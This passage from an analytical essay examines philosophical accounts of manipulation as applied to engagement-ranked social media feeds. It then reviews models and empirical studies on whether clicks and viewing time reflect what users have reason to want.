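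For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, manipulation is hidden influence on someone's decision-making, and on Graff's reading the influencer must hide it intentionally. Alice can see that she is looking at an advertisement, but not that the photos made her more likely to click on it, or that the model had learned this from other people. Even a notice explaining the advertisement might not help. Graff mentions Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad?" feature, which in one example attributes an advertisement for bath bombs to the user's interest in haircare and personal care. It doesn't explain the timing, which is what matters in Alice's case. Still, a company can leave something unexplained without hiding it, so on this account, whether Sharely manipulates Alice depends on whether it hid its influence or only failed to explain it.

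### Whose intention?

Graff argues that accounts like these make it very hard to call a feed manipulative, because it is unclear who has the intention. It could be the company, but most philosophers who analyse group intentions reduce them to the intentions of individuals. Another approach is to credit a company with whatever intention best explains its decisions and public statements. Graff doubts that this would tell us much, because companies control their statements carefully.

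The intention may not belong to anyone inside the company, because a company's decisions can have effects that no individual there could have foreseen, and nobody can intend what they can't foresee. Cappuccio, Sandis and Wyatt take a similar view in their chapter of the collection on online manipulation. In Jongepier and Klenk's summary, manipulation through engagement maximization is an emergent phenomenon, closer to collective action than to anything an individual intends.

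Graff thinks critics of the platforms should not rest their case on the algorithm having intentions, because whether software can have them is too controversial. He gives up on the standard accounts of manipulation and asks instead whether feeds put users' autonomy at risk.

His argument works best against Noggle's 1996 account, which requires a rather specific intention. It works less well against Nys and Engelen, who also require intention but compare a commercial website or app to a billboard. We can call an advertisement manipulative without asking whether the billboard has intentions, because the billboard is a tool and the intentions are the advertiser's.

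Nys and Engelen quote Google's advice to developers as evidence of intention: "[t]o maximize your revenue, consider multiple monetization models for your app". Graff rightly objects that this sentence doesn't show what kind of influence Google has in mind. A ranking formula is better evidence. When engineers give a predicted reply a much larger weight than a predicted like, as in X's published code, they have decided which reactions the feed should favour. This is an intention about how to influence people, though it is far from an intention to make anyone reason badly.

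A company might answer that it only wants to sell things and would be delighted if its customers chose freely. Nys and Engelen reply that the design foreseeably undermines some customers' control over their own choices, and that a company which targets vulnerable groups commits this wrong deliberately. Their example is Facebook, which could reportedly tell when teenagers were feeling insecure. (Graff adds that Facebook denied using this information to target advertisements.)

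Nys and Engelen go further and criticize companies even when customers keep full control. In their example, a woman enjoys running, believes it is good for her and will need new shoes at some point. A company that knows this can get her to buy its shoes without getting her to do anything she would disown. They describe this as exploiting her autonomy without violating it. They object that the company respects her aims only because doing so is good for business.

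This is very close to Klenk's complaint about Cronometer. The chapter's subtitle is "When Roads Are Paved with Bad Intentions", and the intention Nys and Engelen find is the ordinary one of making money. They consider it bad because it comes with indifference to customers' autonomy. They and Klenk would therefore agree about most commercial feeds. They would disagree about a harmful ranking that came about without anyone intending to influence users, since Nys and Engelen hold that manipulation requires a manipulator.

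### Explanation instead of intention

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson drop that requirement in *Manipulative Machines*, a chapter in the same collection. They restate its argument for general readers in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). They imagine an engineer at Instagram who builds a model to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, as measured by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the model shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos calling for insurrection and advertisements for guns. Some users like the videos, while others are repelled but can't look away. The engineer didn't expect this, so it seems wrong to say that he manipulated anyone, and Pepp and her colleagues conclude that the algorithm did.

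To avoid calling every unwelcome influence manipulation, they contrast the algorithm with a stranger in a restaurant. A man three months sober sees someone who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels a strong desire to get drunk. The stranger has affected him without engaging his judgement, but hasn't manipulated him. On their view, influence that bypasses someone's rational decision-making is manipulation only if its tendency to have that effect partly explains why it occurs. The man's reaction doesn't explain why the stranger looks that way, whereas the algorithm shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to.

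Graff thinks this test gives the right verdicts on Alice's feed and Brandon's message. Sharely shows Alice the photos and then the advertisement because the sequence produces clicks, whereas Brandon would have sent his message at the same moment whatever mood she was in. But Graff doubts that the test can be used in practice, because a deep-learning model's outputs are often impossible to explain.

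That objection seems too strong. We can say that hawks have sharp eyes because sharp eyes help them hunt, without tracing their genes. In the same way, we can say that Sharely shows the sequence because similar sequences have led to clicks, without knowing how the model represents Alice.

Graff's doubt has more force against the other half of the view. Pepp and her colleagues require the tendency to bypass judgement to be part of the explanation, but a record of clicks doesn't distinguish people who clicked against their better judgement from people who were interested. People click on the flood warning, for example, because the river is rising. On this account, whether showing a post is manipulative may vary from post to post, and judging each case requires knowing how the post affects the people who see it.

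Klenk needs to know much less, because he has to show only that the purpose of revealing reasons to users doesn't explain the choice of posts. Reading the system's objective and any constraints on it may be enough to show this. His charge is therefore easier to prove, but it also establishes less, since on his account the feed would be just as manipulative if every post in it were worth reading.

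This dispute may be partly about a word. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that philosophers still lack a broad theory of manipulation that covers both its meaning and its moral status. Pepp and her colleagues defend their concept partly as useful, because it directs attention away from particular engineers' intentions and towards the precautions companies should take. In another chapter, Anne Barnhill suggests that before arguing about definitions, we ask what worries people when they call an online influence manipulative and whether they are right to worry. But the definition matters in practice because it determines what evidence would support the charge, such as an engineer's private purpose or a published formula.

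The table applies each account to the same feed. A company that sells advertising runs the invented three-term formula, which ranks the outrage clip first. The engineers want engagement and have given no thought to users' reasons or to this individual user. The user knows roughly that the feed ranks posts by engagement.

| Account | What manipulation requires | Verdict on the feed |
|---|---|---|
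| Klenk | Purposeful influence whose means the aim of revealing reasons does not explain | Manipulative, whichever post comes first |
| Noggle's 1996 account | An attempt to move someone away from what the influencer accepts as ideals for belief, desire or emotion | Not manipulative, since nobody attempted this |
| Noggle's Mistake Account | Influence that induces a mistake, possibly with an intention to influence | Manipulative only if the clip induces a mistake, and perhaps not even then |
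| Baron | The aim of getting someone to do something, with too little concern for her as an agent | The engineers may be manipulating, if an aim that covers users in general is enough |
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | Influence on decisions that the influencer deliberately hides | Probably not manipulative, unless the company conceals how the ranking affects her |
| Nys and Engelen | A manipulator who uses non-rational, typically hidden means for his own ends | The company manipulates, with the feed as its tool |
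| Pepp and her colleagues | Influence that bypasses rational decision-making and occurs partly because it does so | The algorithm manipulates if the clip holds her in this way, but not by showing the flood warning |

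## Does every way of ordering a feed then manipulate?

On Klenk's account, the invented feed is manipulative whichever post comes first, because manipulation depends on why a post is placed where it is. But every feed has to put something first. If every order that ignored users' reasons were manipulative, an alphabetical list of posts would be too, and calling an engagement-ranked feed manipulative would tell us very little about it.

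To see how far the account reaches, we can apply its two conditions to other ways of ordering content. The influence must aim to get the user to do, think or feel something in particular, and the aim of revealing her reasons must not explain the choice of means. The six systems below are simplified types, and real search engines, shops and news sites mix several of them.

### Newest first

Suppose the user opens the app at seven in the evening. The neighbour posted the flood warning at 6.50, the outrage clip went up at 6.15, and the explainer has been there since noon. A chronological feed shows the warning first, then the clip, then the explainer. The warning is first only by luck, since it would have come last if the neighbour had posted it at breakfast. Posting times have no more to do with the user's reasons than predicted replies do.

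They also have nothing to do with her reactions. Suppose the chance that she replies to the clip rises from 0.20 to 0.90. Under the invented engagement formula, the clip's score rises from 1.90 to 5.40. In the chronological feed it stays in second place whatever the chance of a reply, and only a later posting time could move it above the warning. The feed doesn't place any post based on what it will get her to do, so the first condition fails for every post. Some authors may time their posts to catch her, but that influence is theirs, and the rule treats their posts like any others.

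A system can ignore users' reasons completely without manipulating anyone, if it isn't aimed at getting them to do anything. It may still affect them. Researchers have moved people to chronological feeds in experiments, but measuring an effect doesn't show that anyone chose the order to produce it.

### Search results and star ratings

Suppose the user types "river level tonight" into a search engine that ranks pages only by relevance, meaning how closely they match the query. The page with the current gauge reading comes first. The ranking is purposeful influence, because the engine's function is to get her to open the pages at the top. But the gauge page is at the top because it bears on what she asked.

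A search query is better evidence of a user's reasons than a click, because she has put into words what she wants to find out. A page's relevance gives her a reason to read it but not to believe it. If she asks about a river's level, a false rumour might match her query as well as the gauge reading does. That is a defect in the search engine, but on Klenk's view someone who tries to reveal reasons and fails isn't manipulating.

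A second engine ranks the same pages by predicted clicks. The gauge page has a 0.15 chance of a click and a gallery of pictures from last year's flood has a 0.40 chance, so the gallery goes first. The query still determines which pages are included, which is why both are about the river, but the gallery ranks above the gauge page because it is more likely to be clicked. On Klenk's account, the order is therefore manipulative, though the choice of pages isn't.

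Using click data doesn't always have this result. An engineer might count a click as evidence that a page answered the question, and discount it if the searcher came straight back and tried another result. She would then be using clicks to find out which page is relevant, and the aim of answering the query would still explain the order.

Star ratings are a similar case. Klenk counts testimony as a way of revealing reasons, as when the man in his example cites the experts on smoking. If a streaming service lists films by average rating and shows the averages, a viewer learns that people who watched the top film thought it was good, and she can weigh their opinion even if she distrusts it. If the service hides the ratings, she sees a well-liked film at the top but not why it is there, so the case for calling this testimony is weaker. If it ranks films by which ones people start watching, it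 is again ordering them by predicted behaviour.

### Editors with and without a dashboard

The editor of a local news site puts the flood warning at the top of the front page because people near the river need to know about it tonight. She wants to influence what her readers read first, but she chooses this story to show them something they have reason to know. Readers also know that, by convention, the top story is the one the editor considers most important, so they can treat its position as her testimony.

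Editors don't always choose this way. An editor who leads with a crime story to frighten people into voting for his party, without caring whether the story gives them a reason to, is manipulating them. The test concerns how an editor chooses the means of influence, so a human can fail it too.

Suppose the first editor has a traffic dashboard that shows how many people are reading each story. If hardly anyone has opened the flood warning, she might rewrite an unclear headline so that readers can see what the story is about, and the dashboard would then be helping her to reveal reasons. But if she moves the outrage clip to the top because its numbers are climbing, and would have moved any other story with the same numbers, she is doing by hand what the engagement formula does. Klenk makes a similar point about people who post online. The attention economy encourages them to choose the cruder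 or more controversial of two images, and he thinks that choosing it may be manipulative even if they mean no harm.

Klenk's conditions for manipulation don't involve algorithms or personalization. The editor with the dashboard shows everyone the same page but can still be manipulative. At least one court has treated personalization and editorial judgement as opposites, but Klenk's account doesn't use that distinction to decide what is manipulative.

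| Way of ordering | What decides an item's place | Aimed at a particular effect on the user? | Does the aim of revealing reasons explain the place? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | Posting time | No | No | Not manipulative |
| Search ranked by relevance | Match with the query | Yes, opening the pages at the top | Yes, as far as a match shows what she has reason to read | Not manipulative |
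| Search ranked by clicks | Predicted clicks among matching pages | Yes | It explains which pages compete, but not their order | Manipulative in its order |
| Recommendations from star ratings | Other people's verdicts | Yes | Yes, if users can see the verdicts | Not manipulative if the ratings are visible, otherwise unclear |
| Front page chosen by an editor | Her judgement of what readers need to know | Yes | Yes | Not manipulative |
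| Front page chosen by an editor watching a dashboard | Traffic, or her judgement informed by traffic | Yes | Only if her judgement still decides | Manipulative when traffic decides |

### Choosing a rule and choosing an item

The table covers why each item appears where it does in a feed. A platform's reasons for choosing the rule that orders the feed may be quite different.

Suppose a company tests two feeds and finds that people open the app more often with the chronological one, because they are afraid of missing something. It adopts the chronological rule in order to produce that behaviour. If it would have adopted any other rule that got the app opened as often, the aim of revealing reasons to users doesn't explain its choice. The company then meets both conditions for manipulation, even though the feed doesn't place any post according to its effect on users.

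Even if nobody ranks a chronological feed, leaving posts in the order they arrived can be a method of influence if the company does so for its effect. Klenk counts doing nothing as a possible method, since not reacting to someone's call can be a way of provoking her.

The school cafeteria in Klenk's 2020 chapter works the same way. If the board had not rearranged the food, and the kitchen staff had put out the dishes in the order they left the oven, the pupils might still have taken more of whatever came first, but nobody would have put it first to get them to take more. If the board then noticed that the oven order sold more pudding, and kept it because the cafeteria needed the money, it would be choosing a rule for its effect without deciding where any particular dish went.

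The distinction affects what the user can complain about. If the feed ranks by engagement, she can object that the clip is in front of her because it was likely to hold her attention. If the company chose newest-first order to make her check the app, the clip is there because someone posted it at 6.15, and she can object instead that the company set up the whole feed to keep her coming back.

The user couldn't tell from the screen which complaint applies. X's August weights also put the three invented posts in the order C, A, B if she and the neighbour follow each other, the reply bonus applies, and the clip comes from an account she doesn't follow. An engagement-ranked feed and a chronological one would then look identical that evening. Klenk expects such cases. He points out that the sentence "you promised to give it to me!" can belong to a guilt trip or to an innocent conversation, and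 doubts that anyone can tell which without knowing how it came about.

### The objection that nearly all ranking is manipulative

Once we count the choice of a rule as a means of influence, few commercial rankings look safe from the charge of manipulation. A search company may rank by relevance because people return to an engine that answers their questions, and the company can then show them more advertisements. A newspaper's owner may hire an editor with good judgement because that sells subscriptions. A bookshop puts the bestsellers by the door because they sell better there. In each case somebody wants customers to do something and picks a way of ordering things because it works.

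In the 2022 chapter, Klenk says that the manipulator ultimately chooses a means of influence "because it is effective" and not because it reveals reasons. Read strictly, this covers the search company, the newspaper's owner and the bookshop. The critic can then object that the account is too broad. People who call engagement-ranked feeds manipulative usually mean something that isn't equally true of a table in a bookshop.

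Klenk himself objects to rival accounts for being too broad. He rejects the idea that manipulation is whatever lies between persuasion and coercion, partly because dressing up for a job interview would then count. He also criticizes the definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed in 2021 for AI systems that use language, arguing that too broad a definition obscures what manipulation is and burdens designers with too many requirements. But an applicant who wears a suit only because people in suits get hired seems to meet Klenk's own conditions for manipulation. He could reply that the suit shows she takes the job seriously, but by his own standard that matters only if it is why she wore it.

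Klenk has not claimed to have solved the problem of counting too much as manipulation. In a note to the 2020 chapter, he denied that his account makes unreasonably many actions manipulative, using dealings between parents and children as his main example. In 2024, he wrote that avoiding "an overly broad categorisation" remains a key challenge. He was discussing generative AI systems, but ranking raises the same difficulty.

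One reply is that some rules don't aim at any particular behaviour. Klenk's example of purposeful influence is shouting at someone to hold the door, where the person shouting wants a definite thing done. A platform that lists posts by date because this is cheap to run, or easy to understand, doesn't want anything so definite from its users. This reply shows that the account allows for innocent ways of ordering a feed, including chronological order when a company adopts it for reasons like these. But it does little to defend a company that tests several feeds and keeps the one that gets the most visits.

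Another reply is that relevance to a query can stand in for a reason. This is convincing for individual search results, because the match with her question explains why the gauge page ranks above the others. It doesn't answer the critic's point about the rule, since the company may have picked relevance only because it pays. To judge the rule, we need the relaxed version of the account, which allows other motives as long as the motive to reveal reasons is robust. The company passes if it would keep ranking by relevance even when the flood gallery would earn somewhat more, and fails if it would switch to ranking by clicks as soon as that earned more. On this version, making money from an honest ranking isn't manipulative in itself, and the newspaper's owner can also pass if he would keep the editor through a bad year.

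The relaxed version partly loses an advantage of Klenk's account, which was that a published formula could support the charge without any inquiry into what people at the company had in mind. That is still roughly true of items. For rules, we would have to know what the company would have done under different incentives, which a formula doesn't show.

Klenk can't reply that the bookshop's manipulation is very mild, because he holds that an action either is or isn't manipulative and that only its wrongness comes in degrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein could, because on his definition an action is manipulative "to the extent that" it fails to engage someone's capacity for reflection well enough. On Klenk's view, a feed can still contain more or less manipulation if we count placements. For example, a rule may explain the place of the flood warning while predicted engagement explains the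 place of everything else. But no single placement is a milder case of manipulation than another.

Klenk can consistently reply that manipulation is only *pro tanto* wrong, so other considerations can outweigh it. But Klenk would then be conceding the critic's main point. If the bookshop and the engagement-ranked feed are both manipulative, whatever makes the feed worse must be something else, perhaps how much it harms users or how hard it is to avoid. Critics of feeds would then have to argue about those things, and showing that feeds are manipulative would be only the start of their case.

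### Would the same post have come first?

The remaining reply is a test that Klenk suggests as "an initial idea". It compares what a system showed a user with what it would have shown her if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

A feed that aimed to show the user her reasons would plausibly order the three posts as flood warning, explainer, clip (C, B, A). The invented engagement formula gives A, B, C, which is a discrepancy, but the chronological feed has one too. It gives C, A, B, and if the neighbour had posted over breakfast it would have given A, B, C, just like the formula. The test correctly shows that neither feed takes account of her reasons. It can't show that only one of them is trying to get her to do something, so it can't replace the first condition.

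This test can also go wrong if we apply it only once. An editor who sincerely thinks that the clip is the most important story of the day will depart from the ideal order because she is mistaken, not because she is indifferent. An engagement-ranked feed may also match the ideal order by accident. Suppose the predicted chance that the user replies to the warning rises to 0.60, while the clip's chance falls to 0.01 and its expected viewing time to 30 seconds. The scores are now 3.50 for C, 0.85 for B and 0.75 for A, so the feed shows the ideal order, C, B, A, but it still ranks posts by predicted engagement.

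The remedy is to vary the case and see whether the order changes with her reasons or with something else. An editor who found out that the flood warning was a false rumour would take it down, whereas the engagement formula would leave it where it was as long as the forecasts stayed the same. In search, if the gallery becomes more clickable while the gauge page stays just as useful, the relevance-ranked engine keeps its order and the click-ranked engine changes it. The test therefore separates the two search engines, and also the editor who uses the dashboard to improve a headline from the one who simply follows it. It does this regardless of whether anyone was making money, so it is the best answer Klenk has to the breadth objection, at least for systems that aim to influence people in the first place. It still depends on somebody's judgement of what the user has reason to see, which is fairly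 easy when her street is about to flood but much harder on an ordinary evening.

A feed can rank each post by predicted behaviour even though its designer chose that rule to show users what they have reason to see. Suppose an engineer trains a feed on clicks and viewing time because she sincerely believes that people click on what matters to them. On Klenk's account she isn't acting manipulatively, for the same reason that a man who offers a friend bad evidence in good faith isn't. A platform that wants to use her defence has to show that it holds this belief and would change the formula if the belief proved false. How far the belief is true depends on how well clicks and viewing time reflect users' reasons.

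## Does engagement show what users have reason to want?

A platform's best defence is that its engineers train the feed on clicks because they believe people click on what matters to them. Nobody makes users open the app. If they watch one video to the end and scroll past the next, the simplest explanation is that they wanted to see the first one more, and people usually have some reason for what they want. Ranking the feed by users' behaviour would then also track their reasons, without anyone at the company having to decide what is good for them.

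The defence first infers what people prefer from what they do, an approach economists call revealed preference. It then infers what they have reason to want from what they prefer. The first inference has considerable support. Almost anyone would prefer a feed based on their past behaviour to posts chosen at random. The obvious alternative is to ask people what they want, but many economists distrust the answers, because people often act differently from what they say and may tell a researcher what they think the researcher wants to hear.

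### Noise and bias

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that we can't work out someone's preferences from her choices alone. *Recommended Selves* (Brown 2025) illustrates this with a smoker. Someone who sees him light a cigarette can't tell whether he is enjoying a treat he thinks he has earned or feeling ashamed that he bought another packet.

Viewing time is ambiguous in the same way. In another of Brown's examples, a user who spends twelve seconds on a video may like it, may find it eye-catching but a waste of time, or may have stopped scrolling only because his wife was talking to him.

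Platforms can correct for some errors in engagement data by collecting more of it, but only if the errors affect all videos equally. Interruptions, for example, are as likely during good videos as bad ones, so over millions of viewings they cancel out, and a large enough log will still show which videos people like. But if eye-catching videos reliably hold people longer than they would like, the error always favors those videos, and more data only makes the company more confident in the wrong answer.

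### A user in two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled the effects of this kind of error. The platform in their model wants its users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has emptied it, when the guest was hoping he would move the bowl somewhere else.

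The user in the model has a reflective self, which looks ahead, and an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. She sees one post after another, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of a post to her reflective self.
- W is the value of what she would otherwise do with the time that a post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that her reflective self still wants more.
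- p is the chance that a post appeals to her impulsive self, which then goes straight on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and his colleagues call this the content's moreishness.

A session has two parts. In the first, her reflective self is still getting something out of the feed. This part lasts 1/(1 − q) posts on average, and each post is worth v − W to her, since she gives up W to see it. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a post fails to appeal to her impulsive self. This second part lasts p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each one costs her W and gives her nothing. Adding the two parts gives the expected length of a session, T, and its expected value to her, S:

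T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Her reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all. If S would be negative, she stays away, and T is zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness, p | Posts per session | Value of the session to her |
|---|---|---|
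| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (five-sixths) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |

The sessions double in length while their value to her falls to zero. Kleinberg and his colleagues prove that this happens whenever only p changes, so the feed with the longest sessions is always worth nothing to the user. The company would see engagement rise steadily until she suddenly quit, which may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

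The company can't detect the problem from the length of sessions. Suppose it had left p at 0 and instead raised q from 0.8 to about 0.89 by finding posts that held her reflective interest for longer. Her average session would again lengthen from five posts to nine, but it would be worth 9 to her instead of 1.

In the model, more engagement means less value for the user only under certain conditions. If the content with the longest sessions is worse for her than something else the platform could have shown, it must either be more moreish than the content that is best for her or have a higher q and a lower v. The second possibility does not depend on impulse. For example, suppose she wants to learn how to lay sandbags. With a few excellent videos (v = 3, q = 0.5, p = 0), she watches two on average and gets a value of 4. With a padded series (v = 1.2, q = 0.9, p = 0), she watches ten on average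 and gets a value of only 2, even though she decides to watch each video and each is slightly better than doing something else.

Moreish content can also be good. If posts that appeal to impulse are also more enjoyable on reflection, so that v = 2 + p, the value of a session first rises with p, from 5 to about 6.5 when p is 0.55. It then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last more than fourteen posts. Longer sessions therefore indicate more value up to the peak and less value after it, and session length alone doesn't show where the peak is. Engagement is a good guide throughout if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

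The company could learn more by asking users after each session how worthwhile it was. The answers would differ between the two nine-post feeds. In the feed that held her reflective interest, each extra post would add to the session's value. In the moreish one, sessions of three and thirty posts would on average be worth the same, since the longer session usually contains more posts she enjoyed and more she regretted.

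The model shows only that a well-meaning platform could go wrong in this way. It assumes that posts are independent of one another and that users can roughly estimate what a visit will be worth. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. A defender of revealed preference will ask why, since the impulsive self is just as much a part of her, and its preferences are the ones her viewing reveals.

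### Limits people set on themselves

One answer is that people also act on their reflective preferences. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song 2022) describes an experiment in which some participants got a phone feature that let them set a daily time limit for each app, which they usually couldn't override on the spot. They weren't paid to use it. According to figures Brown quotes, 78% set limits that actually restricted them and were still using them in the final weeks, and the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

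This evidence is a problem for the platforms because the participants chose to set limits and weren't just giving a researcher the answer he hoped for. Anyone who thinks choices reveal preferences has to accept that these people preferred to use the apps less, and also that, moment by moment, they preferred to keep using them.

The experiment had 1,933 participants, according to the Hamilton Project's policy brief *Digital addiction* (2026). In another part of it, some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. They kept using social media less after the bonus ended, so the three economists concluded that social media use is partly a habit. The model of the two selves leaves out habit, since in the model what a user did yesterday doesn't affect what she wants today.

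*Digital Addiction* estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That number depends on the economists' model of habit and temptation, whereas the 16% reduction is a direct measurement. Either way, most of the use remains. People who could have cut themselves off after ten minutes mostly didn't, as we would expect if much of what they saw was worth their time.

The evidence is also fairly old. Allcott and colleagues ran the experiment in 2020, with American adults under 65, and both the apps and their ranking models have changed since. It also concerns how long people stay, not what the feed shows them. A user may set a limit of thirty minutes and be quite happy with the posts she sees in that time.

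### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online crowd-working site in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. Participants installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets of their personalized feed while hiding them from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then rated these roughly twenty tweets in random order, answering questions about the author's emotions, their own emotions, and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like this one.

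The table gives the average difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| What participants reported | Engagement feed compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side, in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Partisanship, in political tweets | +0.24 |
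| Anger the participant felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the participant felt | +0.12 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The last two rows matter most for the defence. Experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed than with the newest-first feed. If time spent showed what people wanted, they should have rated the engagement feed's tweets clearly higher. They rated its tweets only very slightly higher overall, and rated its political tweets lower than those from the newest-first feed, which made no predictions. The engagement feed was therefore better at keeping people on Twitter than at finding tweets they said they wanted.

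The overall result is not as bad for Twitter as it may sound. The newest-first feed was hard to beat because it showed only accounts that participants had chosen to follow. Milli and her colleagues point out that the ranker had some influence on those choices too, since people tend to follow accounts that the feed has shown them. A feed that does as well while optimized for a different goal must reflect something about what users want.

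The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only the top of each feed at one point in time. What people say they want is also an imperfect guide to what they have reason to want. The researchers re-sorted the same tweets by participants' stated preferences, a method proposed as a remedy. Much of the partisan content disappeared, but mostly because fewer tweets came from the other side. A voter may well have reason to read a fair criticism of her own party that she would rather not see.

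The audit tested a ranker that X has since replaced with Phoenix, so its results describe a feed that nobody uses now. The closest thing to a follow-up is *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), but its data come from September and October 2024, also before Phoenix.

Researchers asked 715 American users of X how much they cared about nineteen basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and the security of society. A language model labelled which of these values each post in their feeds expressed, and the researchers compared the rankings on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Posts from accounts that people followed matched their own values moderately well, at 0.30. But the values that made the algorithm more likely to promote a post tended to run against the user's own, at −0.15. The mismatch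 was much greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and when the study was repeated the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

Likes and reposts fitted people's values fairly well, with scores between 0.22 and 0.41 for the two parties, but replies hardly did, with 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. Epstein and colleagues suspect that people, and Democrats in particular, reply to posts they object to, and that the ranker learns from this to show them more such posts. They haven't tested this causally, and they had engagement data with labelled values from only 149 people. Their suggestion does fit the invented outrage clip, which comes first because of its reply term. It also complicates the idea, which Li and Gao defend, that a reply is a better sign than a like because it takes more thought, since someone can think hard about a reply and still wish the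 post had never appeared.

### Choice, preference and welfare

The evidence so far concerns the defence's first step, from behaviour to preference. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that the whole inference from behaviour to preference to welfare is weak. Researchers who build recommenders usually say that their systems estimate users' preferences in order to recommend items that are good for those users. Khosrowi and Beck point out that this is a moral justification as well as a technical description, because it assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in philosophy and the behavioural sciences have contradicted.

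The three can easily differ. One evening the user watches the outrage clip, although she would rather have gone to bed. She would have been better off reading the flood warning, which she neither opened nor wanted to open. Someone who says that the feed gave her what she preferred has to explain which of her preferences count (those she has while scrolling, those she would have after thinking about it, or those she would have if she knew about the flood risk) and why satisfying them makes her life better. Khosrowi and Beck call preferences that meet this standard "welfare-relevant", and doubt that recommenders have real information about them.

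A recommender can help people without a theory of welfare, but the company needs some other way to tell whether it does. A company whose only measure of success is engagement can't check whether that measure is a good one. The theory matters most when someone defends a feed by saying that users prefer it, because that defence is only as sound as the theory behind it.

Many recommender systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends to one person what people with a similar history chose. But people with similar histories don't necessarily benefit equally from the same choice. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that two people who visit the same places may feel very differently about the journey. One might hardly notice an hour on the bus, while the other puts up with it because his friends are going. The paper suggests that a system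 that recommends trips should estimate whether a trip is likely to leave the particular person better off, and recommend something safer, or nothing, when that is doubtful.

Estimating that is harder in a feed. A map shows roughly how much time and money a journey takes, but an engagement log doesn't record W, the value of what the user could be doing instead of looking at one more post. W is much higher on an evening when her street may flood than on a wet Sunday when she has nothing to do.

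### What people wouldn't have asked for

Brown's argument gives some reason to hesitate before concluding that platforms should stop watching users and ask them what they want instead. He asks whether recommenders help or hinder people in being themselves, which he divides into two parts. The first, following Harry Frankfurt, is acting on desires that one endorses on reflection. Brown argues that recommenders get in the way of this because the behaviour they learn from is a poor sign of which desires users endorse. For example, a woman who stops at every celebrity headline may wish that she didn't.

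The second part is understanding oneself, which he thinks recommenders can help with. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist it described as "sapphic". She came to realize that she was bisexual. She could hardly have asked for those recommendations beforehand, so if the services had relied only on what she said she wanted, they would have missed something that her behaviour may have shown.

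People sometimes have a reason they haven't noticed, and their behaviour may respond to it before they can put it into words. If so, clicks can contain evidence about such reasons that no questionnaire would collect. This is a better argument for engagement data than the usual one, which treats clicks as a record of what people already know they want, even though surveys are often better at finding that out.

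The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to letting algorithms tell us about our own minds, because it is up to each of us to decide what we believe and want. Brown replies that House treated Netflix's suggestions as raising a question, which she answered herself rather than deferring to Netflix.

A more serious difficulty is that users may not be able to see why they are getting particular recommendations. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed is full of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives to escape their influence. But the feed may be showing her those posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, in which case she has changed her life because of her postcode. Brown therefore thinks that recommenders can reliably help people understand themselves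 only if they explain their recommendations, for example by telling users whether "people like you" means people who behave like them or people who live near them.

Even in House's case, as far as anyone knows, Netflix didn't suggest those series in order to show her anything about herself. On Klenk's account she discovered her reason by accident, as Gorin's voters heard good arguments by accident. The discovery is no less valuable to her, but it does mean that she was lucky, and that the same system might have kept another user watching something from which they learned nothing.

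### Where engagement can stand in for reasons

How far the engineer can rely on engagement depends on which behaviour she records and what kind of post it concerns. A high like prediction may be decent evidence that the flood warning is worth reading. For the outrage clip, the large reply term may mean that people want it or that they feel compelled to respond. Viewing time is an especially poor guide to the explainer. A reader who finds her answer in ten seconds gets more from the post than one who searches for a minute, but the invented formula credits the second reader's visit with fifty more seconds.

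Better signals would improve the first step of the defence, but they wouldn't complete the second. Suppose a user sees a false rumour of a flood. She reads it carefully, likes it and passes it on, and when the platform asks her, she says she wants to see more posts like it. Her impulses and her considered preferences agree. But the river isn't rising, so she has no reason to move her car. Engagement can at best show what people want given what they believe, and a feed has a good deal of influence over those beliefs.

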